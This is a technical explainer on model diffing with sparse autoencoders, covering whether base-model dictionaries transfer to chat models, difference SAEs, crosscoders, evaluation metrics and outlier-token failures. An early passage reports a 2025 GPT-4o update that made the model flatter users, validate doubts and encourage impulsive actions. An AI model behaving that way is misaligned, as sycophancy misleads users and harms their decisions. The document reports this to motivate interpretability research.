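# Sparse autoencoders for comparing base and chat models: reusing a base-model dictionary and training one on activation differences

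## Base models, chat models and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions have a meaning a person can name, such as a topic, a language or a refusal. Researchers first used SAEs to study individual models. They now also use them to compare a base model, which has only learned to continue general text, with the chat model that a developer makes by training the base model further.

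A base model is a network pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. It can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a base model into a chat model. OpenAI first applies supervised fine-tuning on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses to a prompt, a mix of reward signals rates them, and each update makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely.

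Developers choose the reward signals, but have to find out afterwards what behaviour they produced. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that unintentionally made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update did well in the standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished.

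Behavioural tests of this kind only catch what somebody thought to test for. This is why researchers want to compare the insides of the two networks, an approach called model diffing. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason to think this is feasible, which is that fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pre-training, so its effects should be limited in scope and easier to study than a whole model. It is an open question whether such a comparison would have caught the GPT-4o update.

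### Activations in the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(\ell-1)} + \text{(what layer } \ell \text{ adds)}$$

The activation at layer $\ell$ is the value of this vector at one token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in much of the work on this topic, the vector has 2,304 entries and the model has 26 layers. Later layers and the final prediction depend on the stream's contents, so it is a natural place to look.

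Fine-tuning changes the network's weights but not its architecture. Given the same text, the base and chat models therefore produce activation vectors of the same length at each layer, $x^{\text{base}}$ and $x^{\text{chat}}$. Because the chat model's weights start from the base model's, a direction has a fair chance of meaning the same thing in both models. Every method below assumes to some degree that it does.

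### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most single entries of an activation are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents each concept as its own direction, and can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions because the directions overlap and only a few are active at any one token. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

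It has two parts. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list of non-negative numbers $f(x)$, almost all of them zero. A decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation. In the notation of Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, lightly adapted:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

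Each position $i$ in the list is a latent. Its value $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly the latent is active, and the column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix is the direction it writes. The full set of directions is the dictionary. For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used 16,384 latents, about seven for each dimension of the activation. The function $\sigma$ keeps the values non-negative and, in some designs, sets most of them to zero. Training runs the language model over a large corpus, collects activations at one layer, and adjusts the weights of the SAE to make the reconstruction loss small:

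$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

With this loss alone, the SAE could use thousands of latents at every token, and the result would be no easier to read than the activation itself. Training therefore also has to force the SAE to be sparse, meaning that it uses only a few latents at each token.

The older method adds an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$, on the size of the latent values, and a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training can avoid the penalty by shrinking the values and stretching the directions to compensate. A worse problem is shrinkage, where the penalty makes the values of active latents too small. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single latent whose correct value is 1. With $\lambda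 = 1$, training minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f = 1/2$. The latent is correctly active, but its value is half what it should be. This error matters when measuring whether a concept grew stronger during fine-tuning.

TopK drops the sparsity penalty. At each token it keeps the $k$ largest latent values and sets the others to zero, so the user chooses the sparsity directly and no penalty shrinks the values that are kept. It also uses the same number of latents for every token, whether the token is simple or complicated.

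BatchTopK relaxes this by pooling the budget across a batch of $n$ tokens and keeping the $n \times k$ largest values. Bussmann and colleagues found that a BatchTopK SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, they replace the pooled rule with a fixed threshold so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in its batch. The threshold is the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over many batches.

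The choice of sparsity method matters when an SAE is applied to a model it wasn't trained on. A TopK SAE uses $k$ latents on any model, so a poor fit can show up only as worse reconstruction. With a fixed threshold or an L1-trained SAE, the number of active latents can also change. It may well rise if the chat model's activations simply have larger norms, and Minder and colleagues observed larger norms in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

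A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Take an activation with three entries, $x = (3,\ 1.28,\ 1.54)$, and a TopK SAE with $k = 2$, zero biases and three latents with these directions:

$$d_1 = (1, 0, 0), \quad d_2 = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8), \quad d_3 = (0,\ 0.8,\ -0.6)$$

Let the encoder measure how far $x$ extends along each direction. It gets 3 for the first, $0.6 \times 1.28 + 0.8 \times 1.54 = 2$ for the second, and 0.1 for the third. TopK keeps the first two, and the decoder adds them up:

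$$\hat{x} = 3\,d_1 + 2\,d_2 = (3,\ 1.2,\ 1.6)$$

The error is $(0,\ 0.08,\ -0.06)$, with a squared length of 0.01. It equals the contribution of the third latent, which was not kept. If $d_1$ stood for "this text is French" and $d_2$ for "a question", the activation would represent a French question plus a small remainder. A real dictionary has many more directions than dimensions, so the directions overlap and the encoder has to learn which of several similar ones to use.

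### Measuring how good an SAE is

L0 is the average number of active latents per token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\#\{i : f_i(x) > 0\}\,\big]$$

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), who benchmarked more than 200 SAEs in *SAEBench*, give 20 to 200 as the typical range because earlier work found the most interpretable latents there.

Unexplained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction misses. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper on why latents stop being active during training, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)

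, gives the formula for explained variance, and one minus that is:

$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\sum_j \operatorname{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \operatorname{Var}(x_j)}$$

Here $j$ runs over the entries of the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and an SAE that always returned the average activation would score 1. Many papers, including *ProtSAE* (2025), a study of protein models, instead report normalised mean squared error, which is the mean squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average. The two measures agree when the reconstruction errors average to zero, which is roughly true on the model that supplied the training data but may not be on a different model. For example, if fine-tuning shifted every activation by the same vector and the SAE failed to reconstruct that shift, the normalised error would rise, but the variance formula would give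 the same score because it subtracts out the average error. Comparing figures across papers therefore requires checking which formula each paper uses.

Both measures treat all parts of the activation alike, although some parts matter more to the model's output than others. Splicing tests the output directly. The experimenter runs the model up to the chosen layer, replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$, lets the remaining layers run on, and records the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Write $\text{CE}(x)$ for the loss of the untouched model, $\text{CE}(\hat{x})$ for the loss after splicing, and $\text{CE}(0)$ for the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. Then:

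$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x)}{\text{CE}(0) - \text{CE}(x)}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that returned only zeros would score 0%.

High scores are easy to get on this scale because zeroing the whole residual stream at a layer wrecks the model. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) measured a loss of 1.70 for the unmodified chat version of Mistral-7B and 10.37 after zeroing. An SAE that raised the loss by 0.4 would still recover about 95%, even though that increase lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about a third. Kissane and colleagues call the zero baseline very unrealistic. The raw increase in loss is worth reporting alongside the percentage.

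Good scores on all of these measures do not guarantee useful latents. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1 and offer no insight into the model. Experiments in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, support this concern. The type of SAE with the best explained variance did poorly on the measures of latent quality, while the type with the best latents reconstructed activations poorly.

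### Two procedures and two questions

The first procedure reuses a base SAE, one that somebody has already trained on the base model. The user runs the chat model on some text, passes its activations through the old encoder and reads off the latents:

$$x^{\text{chat}} \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x^{\text{chat}})\, d_i$$

Reusing a base model's sparse autoencoder on the chat model requires no new training, and existing labels for its latents still apply if the latents keep their meaning. Kissane and colleagues found that the autoencoder often still reconstructs the chat model's activations well.

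The second procedure trains a new SAE, a difference SAE, on what changed. Both models read the same text, and the user subtracts one activation from the other at every token:

$$\delta = x^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}}, \qquad \delta \approx b + \sum_i g_i(\delta)\, u_i$$

The latent values $g_i$ and directions $u_i$ now describe kinds of change. Anything the two models represent identically cancels in the subtraction, so the latents don't need to encode it. This approach requires training a new autoencoder for each pair of models and running both models to compute the latents.

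The usual third option is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder is a single SAE trained on both models at once. Its encoder takes both models' activations and gives each latent one value $f_i$, which the decoder multiplies by two separate directions, $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{chat}}$, to rebuild the two activations. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the loss as the ordinary SAE loss with the reconstruction errors of both models added together and a sparsity penalty that includes the lengths of both directions. If $d_i^{\text{base}}$ shrinks to almost zero while $d_i^{\text{chat}}$ stays long, the latent looks specific to the chat model, although with an L1 penalty it often isn't. Lindsey and colleagues trained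 a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model and found between four and five thousand apparently specific to each. The two directions were highly aligned for almost all the shared latents, which gives some support to the assumption that directions keep their meaning, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative.

People use these tools to find out whether they can interpret the chat model without training a new SAE after every round of fine-tuning, and to find out what the fine-tuning changed. An SAE can do well on the first question and still miss the answer to the second, as the invented example shows. Suppose that fine-tuning moves the activation from $(3,\ 1.28,\ 1.54)$ to $(3,\ 2,\ 1)$. The encoder now gets 3, 2 and 1 for the three directions. TopK keeps the first two, whose values have not changed, so the reconstruction is still $(3,\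 1.2,\ 1.6)$. This captures 13/14 of the squared length of the new activation, about 93%, so it describes the chat model's activation fairly well. But it captures none of the change, because every latent has the same value as before and the whole effect of fine-tuning is in the reconstruction error. A difference SAE would train on the difference between the two activations, which is $(0,\ 0.72,\ -0.54)$, or $0.9\,d_3$.

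The numbers in this example were chosen to produce this result. If fine-tuning had strengthened $d_2$ instead, the base SAE would have shown the change immediately, under a label people already understood. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that a base SAE can reveal the chat model using existing concepts in new contexts, while a crosscoder describes the difference through concepts specific to one model. They suspect that the crosscoder becomes preferable as fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total computation, but they leave the exact conditions open.

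A difference SAE misses features that both models represent identically. If both models represent "this text is French" equally strongly and in the same direction, subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes it, so no latent in the difference dictionary will show that the chat model has recognised French.

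## How to test whether a base-model SAE works on the chat model

The test is whether the base SAE reconstructs the chat model's activations about as well as an SAE trained on those activations does. Reusing the latents depends on this, because a latent's value means little if the SAE's reconstruction is far from the real activation. But good reconstruction does not guarantee that the latents' old labels still hold. A latent that responded to French text in the base model could respond to something else in the chat model while the overall reconstruction stays good, so the labels need a separate check.

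### Running the test

The first step is to choose a layer that has a base-model SAE. Any layer can be used for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, because *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) provides SAEs for all of them. Many other models have SAEs for only a few layers, often near the middle.

A base SAE is worth testing on both pre-training text, such as web pages, and conversations. The SAE was trained on pre-training text, so if it does worse on the chat model with the same kind of text, the change of model is responsible. Conversations show how the SAE will do in actual use, but they change the text and the model at the same time. They should include replies generated by the chat model (usually called rollouts), because that is where behaviours such as refusing a request occur.

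The user then runs both models on the same tokens and stores their activations at the chosen layer. Without the base model's activations, a low score on the chat model could mean either that the SAE transfers poorly or that it was already poor on the base model. Most researchers leave out the token that marks the start of a text, and some also leave out other tokens with extremely large activations, because a base SAE can reconstruct these activations so badly that the errors dominate every average.

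The user then encodes both sets of activations with the base SAE, keeping its weights and thresholds fixed, and computes L0 and unexplained variance for each model.

The base SAE's score on the chat model also needs to be compared with a ceiling, which is the score of an SAE trained on the chat model with the same layer, width, sparsity method and amount of training data. If the chat SAE had less training, the ceiling is too low and the base SAE looks better than it is. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released chat SAEs for the Gemma 3 models that began as copies of the base SAEs and were then trained further on the chat models' replies. An SAE like this can still serve as a ceiling for reconstruction, but it is weaker evidence about which latents an SAE would learn from the chat model's activations from scratch, because it started with the base SAE's latents.

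The last step is to splice each SAE's reconstruction into the chat model in turn and record how much the loss rises:

$$\Delta_{\text{base SAE}} = \text{CE}(\hat{x}_{\text{base SAE}}) - \text{CE}(x^{\text{chat}})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{chat SAE}} = \text{CE}(\hat{x}_{\text{chat SAE}}) - \text{CE}(x^{\text{chat}})$$

The difference between these two numbers is the extra prediction loss from reusing the base-model SAE instead of training a new one. The comparison is fair only if both SAEs have a similar number of active latents (L0), because an SAE with more active latents usually reconstructs better. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at several levels of sparsity and plotted the loss increase against L0, so that readers can compare the two kinds of SAE at the same L0.

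### The Mistral-7B result

Kissane and colleagues first reported in July 2024 that SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models. They trained one SAE on Mistral-7B and one on its chat version, Mistral-7B-Instruct, using the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and used the residual stream entering layer 16, halfway through the network. They tested transfer on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from the Pile, with no chat formatting and excluding the outlier tokens, which were less than 1% of the total.

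| SAE | Model | L0 | Loss, unmodified | Loss, spliced | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 1.51 | 1.63 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 96.82% | 52.6% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 98.85% | 60.9% |

The bottom two rows are the transfer test. Deleting the activation in the chat model raises the loss to 10.37, so for the base SAE:

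$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{1.80 - 1.70}{10.37 - 1.70} = 1 - \frac{0.10}{8.67} \approx 98.85\%$$

The chat SAE recovers 99.01%, almost the same as the base SAE, and the raw losses are also close. Splicing in the base SAE lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 9.5%, compared with about 7.7% for the chat SAE. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE on each model, so the 0.02 gap in loss could partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

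The other columns are less favourable to the base SAE, which explains 60.9% of the variance in the chat model's activations, against 69.2% for the chat SAE. This leaves it with about a quarter more unexplained variance. It also uses 126 latents per token (L0), against 101 for the chat SAE and 95 when it runs on the base model. At equal L0, the gap in explained variance would probably be wider than 8 points.

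The base SAE's reconstruction of the activation is clearly worse, but the chat model predicts the next token almost as well from it. The extra error must therefore lie mostly in directions that the later layers hardly use to predict text from the Pile. Those directions could still hold much of what fine-tuning changed, as in the invented example earlier.

Transfer in the opposite direction went worse. The chat SAE raised the base model's loss by 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the base SAE, and explained variance fell to 52.6%. I think this is weak evidence that fine-tuning discarded some of what the base model represents, so that a chat SAE never learns it. The chat SAE used only 72 latents on the base model, which by itself would hurt its reconstruction, and the pattern reversed in the other model pair that transferred.

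For that pair, Qwen1.5 0.5B and its chat version, the chat SAE explained 69.9% of the base model's variance, only 4.5 percentage points less than the base SAE did. The base SAE explained 59.2% of the chat model's variance, 16.9 points less than the chat SAE did. The two pairs gave opposite results, so there is no general rule about which direction transfers better.

### Why loss recovered is a poor headline number

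The deletion loss is 10.37 for both Mistral models, which is the natural logarithm of 32,000, the number of tokens in Mistral's vocabulary. Mistral's layers have no bias terms, so an activation of all zeros stays zero through the rest of the network, and the model gives every token the same probability. Loss recovered therefore compares the SAE with a model that guesses at random from the whole vocabulary.

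Almost any SAE beats that baseline, so a high score can be misleading. The chat SAE's score of 96.82% on the base model looks good, but it increased the loss by more than twice as much as the base SAE did.

Kissane and colleagues suggest expressing the loss increase as the reduction in training compute that would have produced a model with the same loss as the spliced one. This gives a sense of scale that a percentage relative to random guessing does not.

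The Qwen pair shows a different problem, which also affects raw loss. On the Pile, splicing the base SAE into the chat model raised the loss by 0.24, while splicing in the chat SAE raised it by 0.43. The base SAE therefore did better on loss than the chat SAE, which was supposed to set the upper limit, and it used fewer latents per token (18 compared with 27). But it explained 59.2% of the variance, while the chat SAE explained 76.1%.

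For the Qwen chat model, a less accurate reconstruction of the activation gave better predictions. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning had made the model worse at predicting this kind of text, with a loss of 2.99 against 2.29 for the base model. The base SAE can only build reconstructions from directions it learned on the base model, so it may undo part of the fine-tuning and restore some of the lost ability. If so, the loss improved because the reconstruction was unfaithful to the chat model. Nobody has tested this explanation for the Qwen pair.

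KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, avoids this problem. Let $p$ be the unmodified chat model's distribution over the next token $t$, and $\hat{p}$ the distribution after splicing:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \hat{p}) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{\hat{p}(t)}$$

The KL divergence between the chat model's output distributions with and without the SAE is zero only when the two match, so an SAE cannot improve its score by making the chat model behave more like the base model. McDougall and colleagues train some of their SAEs on this measure in a short extra stage. It would work equally well for transfer tests, though published tests mostly report loss.

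### Testing on conversations

The Pile results don't measure how well a base SAE works on the text a chat model is meant for, so Kissane and colleagues ran a small test. They took about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer each one, always choosing the most likely next token. They then spliced in each SAE at only the reply tokens and, separately, at only the user's prompt tokens.

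On the replies, the chat SAE raised the loss from 0.16 to 0.46 and the base SAE raised it to 0.49. The chat SAE explained 54.4% of the variance with 168 active latents, and the base SAE explained 49.7% with 190. The base SAE again did nearly as well as the chat SAE, but the chat SAE explained 15 points less variance on replies than on Pile text, the only text either SAE was trained on. A small gap is weaker evidence of transfer when both SAEs reconstruct the activations poorly than when both reconstruct them well.

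The unmodified loss is low because the model is predicting text it has just written. It gives its own tokens a geometric mean probability of about 85%. Splicing in the chat SAE cuts this to 63%, and splicing in the base SAE cuts it to 61%. These are large drops, yet loss recovered stays above 97% for both. The deletion loss also moved to 12.92, higher than random guessing would give, because the experimenters deleted activations only in the reply and not in the prompt. The percentages from the two tests therefore can't be compared directly.

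On the prompts, the base SAE left Mistral's loss at 3.25, and the chat SAE lowered it slightly (100.9% loss recovered). The results for the Qwen chat model were stranger, as its own chat SAE raised the loss on prompts from 4.20 to 6.55, while the base SAE lowered it to 3.69. Kissane and colleagues warn that these figures are hard to interpret because instruction fine-tuning does not train a model to predict what the user will write. Loss on the replies is therefore a more sensible measure.

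Lieberum and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on Gemma 2 9B later in 2024. As a ceiling for comparison, they trained chat SAEs at three layers on pre-training documents wrapped in the chat model's formatting. They then had the chat model generate 1,024 replies to prompts from a dataset Google had used to fine-tune an earlier model, and compared the base and chat SAEs on those replies.

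The base SAEs raised the loss almost as little as the chat SAEs did. The gap in unexplained variance was larger, as it was for Mistral with a different type of SAE. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly re-weights features the base model already had, and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. A base SAE would miss the new features, which would lower its explained variance but barely affect the loss. They offer this as speculation, and the test cannot confirm it because it does not show what the unexplained part of the activations contains.

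Another test is to shrink the chat model's activations to the base model's average size, which should help the base SAE if the problem is that the chat activations are larger overall. On Gemma 2 9B, this rescaling reduced the number of active latents but made the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction very slightly worse. A difference in overall size was therefore not what limited the base SAEs on that model.

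A comparison without a ceiling can make transfer look better than it is. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) wanted to use Gemma Scope latents to remove biology knowledge from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. To check that a base-model SAE would work on the chat model, they inserted one into both models and measured the loss on 409,000 tokens of web text. The SAE raised the loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model, and they concluded that it transfers.

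The two numbers are close, so the SAE works almost as well on the chat model as on the base model. But a loss increase of 0.886 cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct token by almost 60%, so replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction makes both models much worse at prediction. The test did not include an SAE trained on the chat model, so we don't know whether one would have done better.

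### Separating the text from the model

When a base SAE does worse on a chat model's conversations, the cause could be the unfamiliar model or the unfamiliar text. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in the broadest test of transfer so far. The test covers six base models and their chat versions: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. It uses three layers for each, at roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of the model's depth.

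They trained a TopK SAE on each base model and layer, with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active at each token. The training text was 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned web-text collection. With TopK, L0 cannot drift between models as it did for Mistral. They then measured unexplained variance in three conditions:

1. The base model reads web text.
2. The base model reads conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real exchanges between users and chatbots.
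3. The chat model reads the same kind of conversations.

Moving from condition 1 to condition 2 changes only the text, to conversations, and raised unexplained variance by about 5%; switching to the chat model in condition 3, with the text unchanged, added another 2 to 3%. These figures suggest that most of the base SAE's added error on chat activations comes from the text, so training a base SAE partly on conversations would probably remove much of it.

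Galichin and colleagues do not specify whether these increases are relative or in percentage points. If an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained in condition 1, a total rise of 8 percentage points would take it to 28%, while a relative rise of 8% would take it to 21.6%. The axes of their chart run to 30% or 35%, which fits either reading. Until someone checks the underlying data, it is safer to assume percentage points, since that reading is less favourable for transfer.

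The design also leaves out a fourth condition, in which the chat model reads web text. Kissane and colleagues tested this condition on the Pile and found a larger effect from changing the model. On the same text, their base SAE left 31.9% of the variance unexplained on Mistral-7B and 39.1% on the chat version, a rise of 7.2 points. The two studies used different models, layers and types of SAE, so their results do not contradict each other, but the difference suggests that the 2 to 3% figure cannot be assumed for a new model.

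To estimate the best performance the base SAEs could reach, Galichin and colleagues trained chat SAEs on the chat models' activations over conversations. The base SAEs did about 9% worse than these. That gap is slightly larger than the 7 to 8% drop from the base SAEs' own performance on the base model with web text, so the chat SAEs must have reconstructed conversations a little better than the base SAEs reconstructed web text. The base SAEs apparently did worse on conversations because they had not trained on enough of them, not because conversations are harder to reconstruct. However, the chat SAEs were trained on both the right model and the right text, and the 9% gap combines these two advantages. An SAE trained on the base model's activations over conversations would show how much each one contributes.

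The chat SAEs were also trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, compared with 2 billion for the base SAEs, a limit that Galichin and colleagues attribute to the amount of computing required. With equal training the chat SAEs would probably improve, so the true gap is likely to be 9% or more, though it is hard to guess how much more. In one set-up in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), increasing the training data from 5 million to 50 million randomly chosen tokens raised loss recovered only from 0.972 to 0.977. But those SAEs had 1,800 to 2,000 latents active at each token, far more than usual, and loss recovered changes little when an SAE already near the top of the range improves.

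Qwen2.5 was the exception in this study, with very little degradation in any condition. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's base models having trained on a substantial amount of conversation data, which would make the base and chat models more alike. This explains quite well why switching from the base model to the chat model caused little degradation, but less well why switching from pretraining text to conversations also caused little. The Qwen SAEs, like all the others, had trained only on SlimPajama, and a base model's familiarity with conversations does not obviously help an SAE that has rarely seen any.

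Another possibility is that a few very large activations dominate the variance in Qwen2.5, so the SAE could score well by reconstructing those accurately even if it reconstructed the rest poorly. Comparing the scores with and without the largest activations would test this. Whatever the cause, it does not apply to every Qwen model, since the base SAE lost a lot of explained variance on the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B.

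Galichin and colleagues tested no layer beyond about three-quarters of the way through each model, and some evidence suggests that transfer gets worse near the output. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They then spliced both kinds of SAE into the instruction-tuned model. From layer 1 to layer 23, the two performed almost identically. At layer 27, the deepest they tested, the base SAE raised the loss more than the chat SAE did, and much more on replies to instructions.

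This result comes from one model of an unusual type, so it is a reason to test late layers but doesn't yet establish a rule about them. To compute explained variance, most others divide the squared error by the variance of the activations, but Wang and colleagues divide it by the activations' average squared length. Their formula gives a higher score for the same reconstruction when the average activation is far from zero.

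The largest model in any of these tests has 9 billion parameters, so how well SAEs transfer in much larger models remains open.

### What a transfer claim should report

There is no agreed measure of SAE quality, as McDougall and colleagues acknowledge, so a claim that an SAE transfers needs several numbers:

- Unexplained variance for the base SAE on the base model, the base SAE on the chat model, and the chat SAE on the chat model, with the formula and with differences in percentage points.
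- L0 in each of those cases, or a comparison at matched L0.
- The raw increase in loss from splicing in each SAE, measured on the chat model's replies if the text is conversational, and preferably the KL divergence from the unmodified chat model. If loss recovered appears at all, the deletion loss should appear beside it.
- The layer, the text, whether it used the chat format, and which tokens the experimenter excluded.
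- The data and number of tokens behind each SAE, and whether the chat SAE started from the base SAE's weights.

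## Where transfer fails and how to repair it

A base SAE can score well on average and still fail badly on some tokens, models and layers. The known failures occur on a few tokens with extremely long activation vectors, in model pairs that differ unusually much after fine-tuning, and in the layers nearest the output. Briefly training the SAE further on the chat model's activations fixes the problem with long activation vectors, but it is less clear that this fixes the other two.

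### Tokens with extreme norms

In many transformers, a few tokens have activations whose norm, or length as a vector, is far above average. The most common is the beginning-of-text token, a marker placed in front of every text. Kissane and colleagues found that their SAEs reconstructed these high-norm activations very badly when applied to the model in the pair they weren't trained on.

To identify them, they rescaled each model's activations to an average norm of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, and set a threshold for each model family. They then counted the tokens above it in 100,000 tokens of the Pile:

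| Model | Threshold | Share of tokens above it | Which tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 50 | 0.05% | all beginning-of-text |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, chat | 50 | 0.17% | 29% beginning-of-text, 71% others in the first 10 positions |
| Gemma v1 2B | 300 | 0.19% | all beginning-of-text |
| Gemma v1 2B, chat | 300 | 0.19% | all beginning-of-text |
| Mistral-7B | 200 | 0.19% | 63% beginning-of-text, 26% first newline, 11% paragraph symbols |
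| Mistral-7B, chat | 200 | 0.22% | 53% beginning-of-text, 46% newlines |

The thresholds are about 1.6 times the average norm for Qwen, 3 times for Mistral and 6.6 times for Gemma. They follow no common rule, so a user has to look at the distribution of norms for each new model.

Such a small share of tokens can dominate a score because reconstruction error grows with the square of the activation norm. Suppose that 0.2% of tokens have activations with 20 times the norm of the rest. Each has 400 times the squared norm of an ordinary activation, and together they account for about 44% of the total squared norm. An SAE that failed only on these tokens would have a poor average score even though it worked well on all the others. In the Kissane tests, these tokens inflated the average L0 as well as the average error.

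Kissane and colleagues report that splicing, or replacing these activations with the SAE's reconstruction, caused cascading errors. The errors probably spread through attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Many models attend heavily to the first token of a text, so a bad reconstruction there can disturb the prediction at every later position.

A base SAE probably fails on these tokens because it has learned to fit one particular vector. Nothing comes before the beginning-of-text token, so a given model always produces the same activation for it. Fine-tuning may change that vector by only a small proportion, but if the vector is 20 times the average length, a 5% change is as long as an average activation.

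Fine-tuning can also create new outliers. Multiplying the table's figures shows that beginning-of-text tokens above the threshold make up about 0.05% of all tokens in both Qwen models, so the chat model's extra 0.12% comes entirely from other tokens near the start of the text. In Mistral, newlines above the threshold rise from about 0.05% of all tokens in the base model to 0.10% in the chat model. A token exclusion list made using the base model would therefore miss some of the chat model's outliers.

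The problem is visible in a plot of each token's squared error against its activation norm, with the error on a logarithmic axis. When Kissane and colleagues plotted this for the Qwen chat SAE on the base model's activations, some of the activations with the largest norms had enormous errors. The user can then report every score with and without the tokens above the threshold.

Excluding those tokens makes the averages readable, but the SAE still cannot describe them. Kissane and colleagues do not consider exclusion ideal. This limitation matters more in conversations than in web text because chat formatting puts special markers and newlines at the start of every exchange.

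### Model pairs that differ too much

Gemma v1 2B was the only pair in the Kissane study where transfer failed outright. The SAE trained on the base model did not work on the chat model, even after Kissane and colleagues excluded the outliers. They attribute the failure to Tom Lieberum's finding that the two models' weights differ far more than is usual between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

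A 2024 course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, shows such a failure in detail. It used existing base SAEs on two models that others had fine-tuned for narrow tasks: a version of Gemma v1 2B trained on Python code, and MetaMath, a version of Mistral-7B trained on mathematics problems. The Gemma SAE had 16,384 latents at layer 6, and the Mistral SAE had 65,536 at layer 8. The test text was about 256,000 tokens from each SAE's training data.

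| Model | L0 | Loss, unmodified | Loss, spliced | Explained variance | Latents that never fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 83 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 0.68 | 0.76% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 90 | 1.94 | 2.10 | 0.58 | 0.64% |
| Gemma v1 2B | 54 | 2.65 | 3.16 | 0.97 | 48.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B, Python | 85 | 3.29 | 7.50 | −10.27 | 0.1% |

The Mistral SAE transferred about as well as it did to Mistral's chat version. Splicing it in raised the loss by almost the same amount on both models, and explained variance fell by 10 points. Splicing the Gemma SAE into the Python model raised the loss by 4.21, which cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct token by more than 98%.

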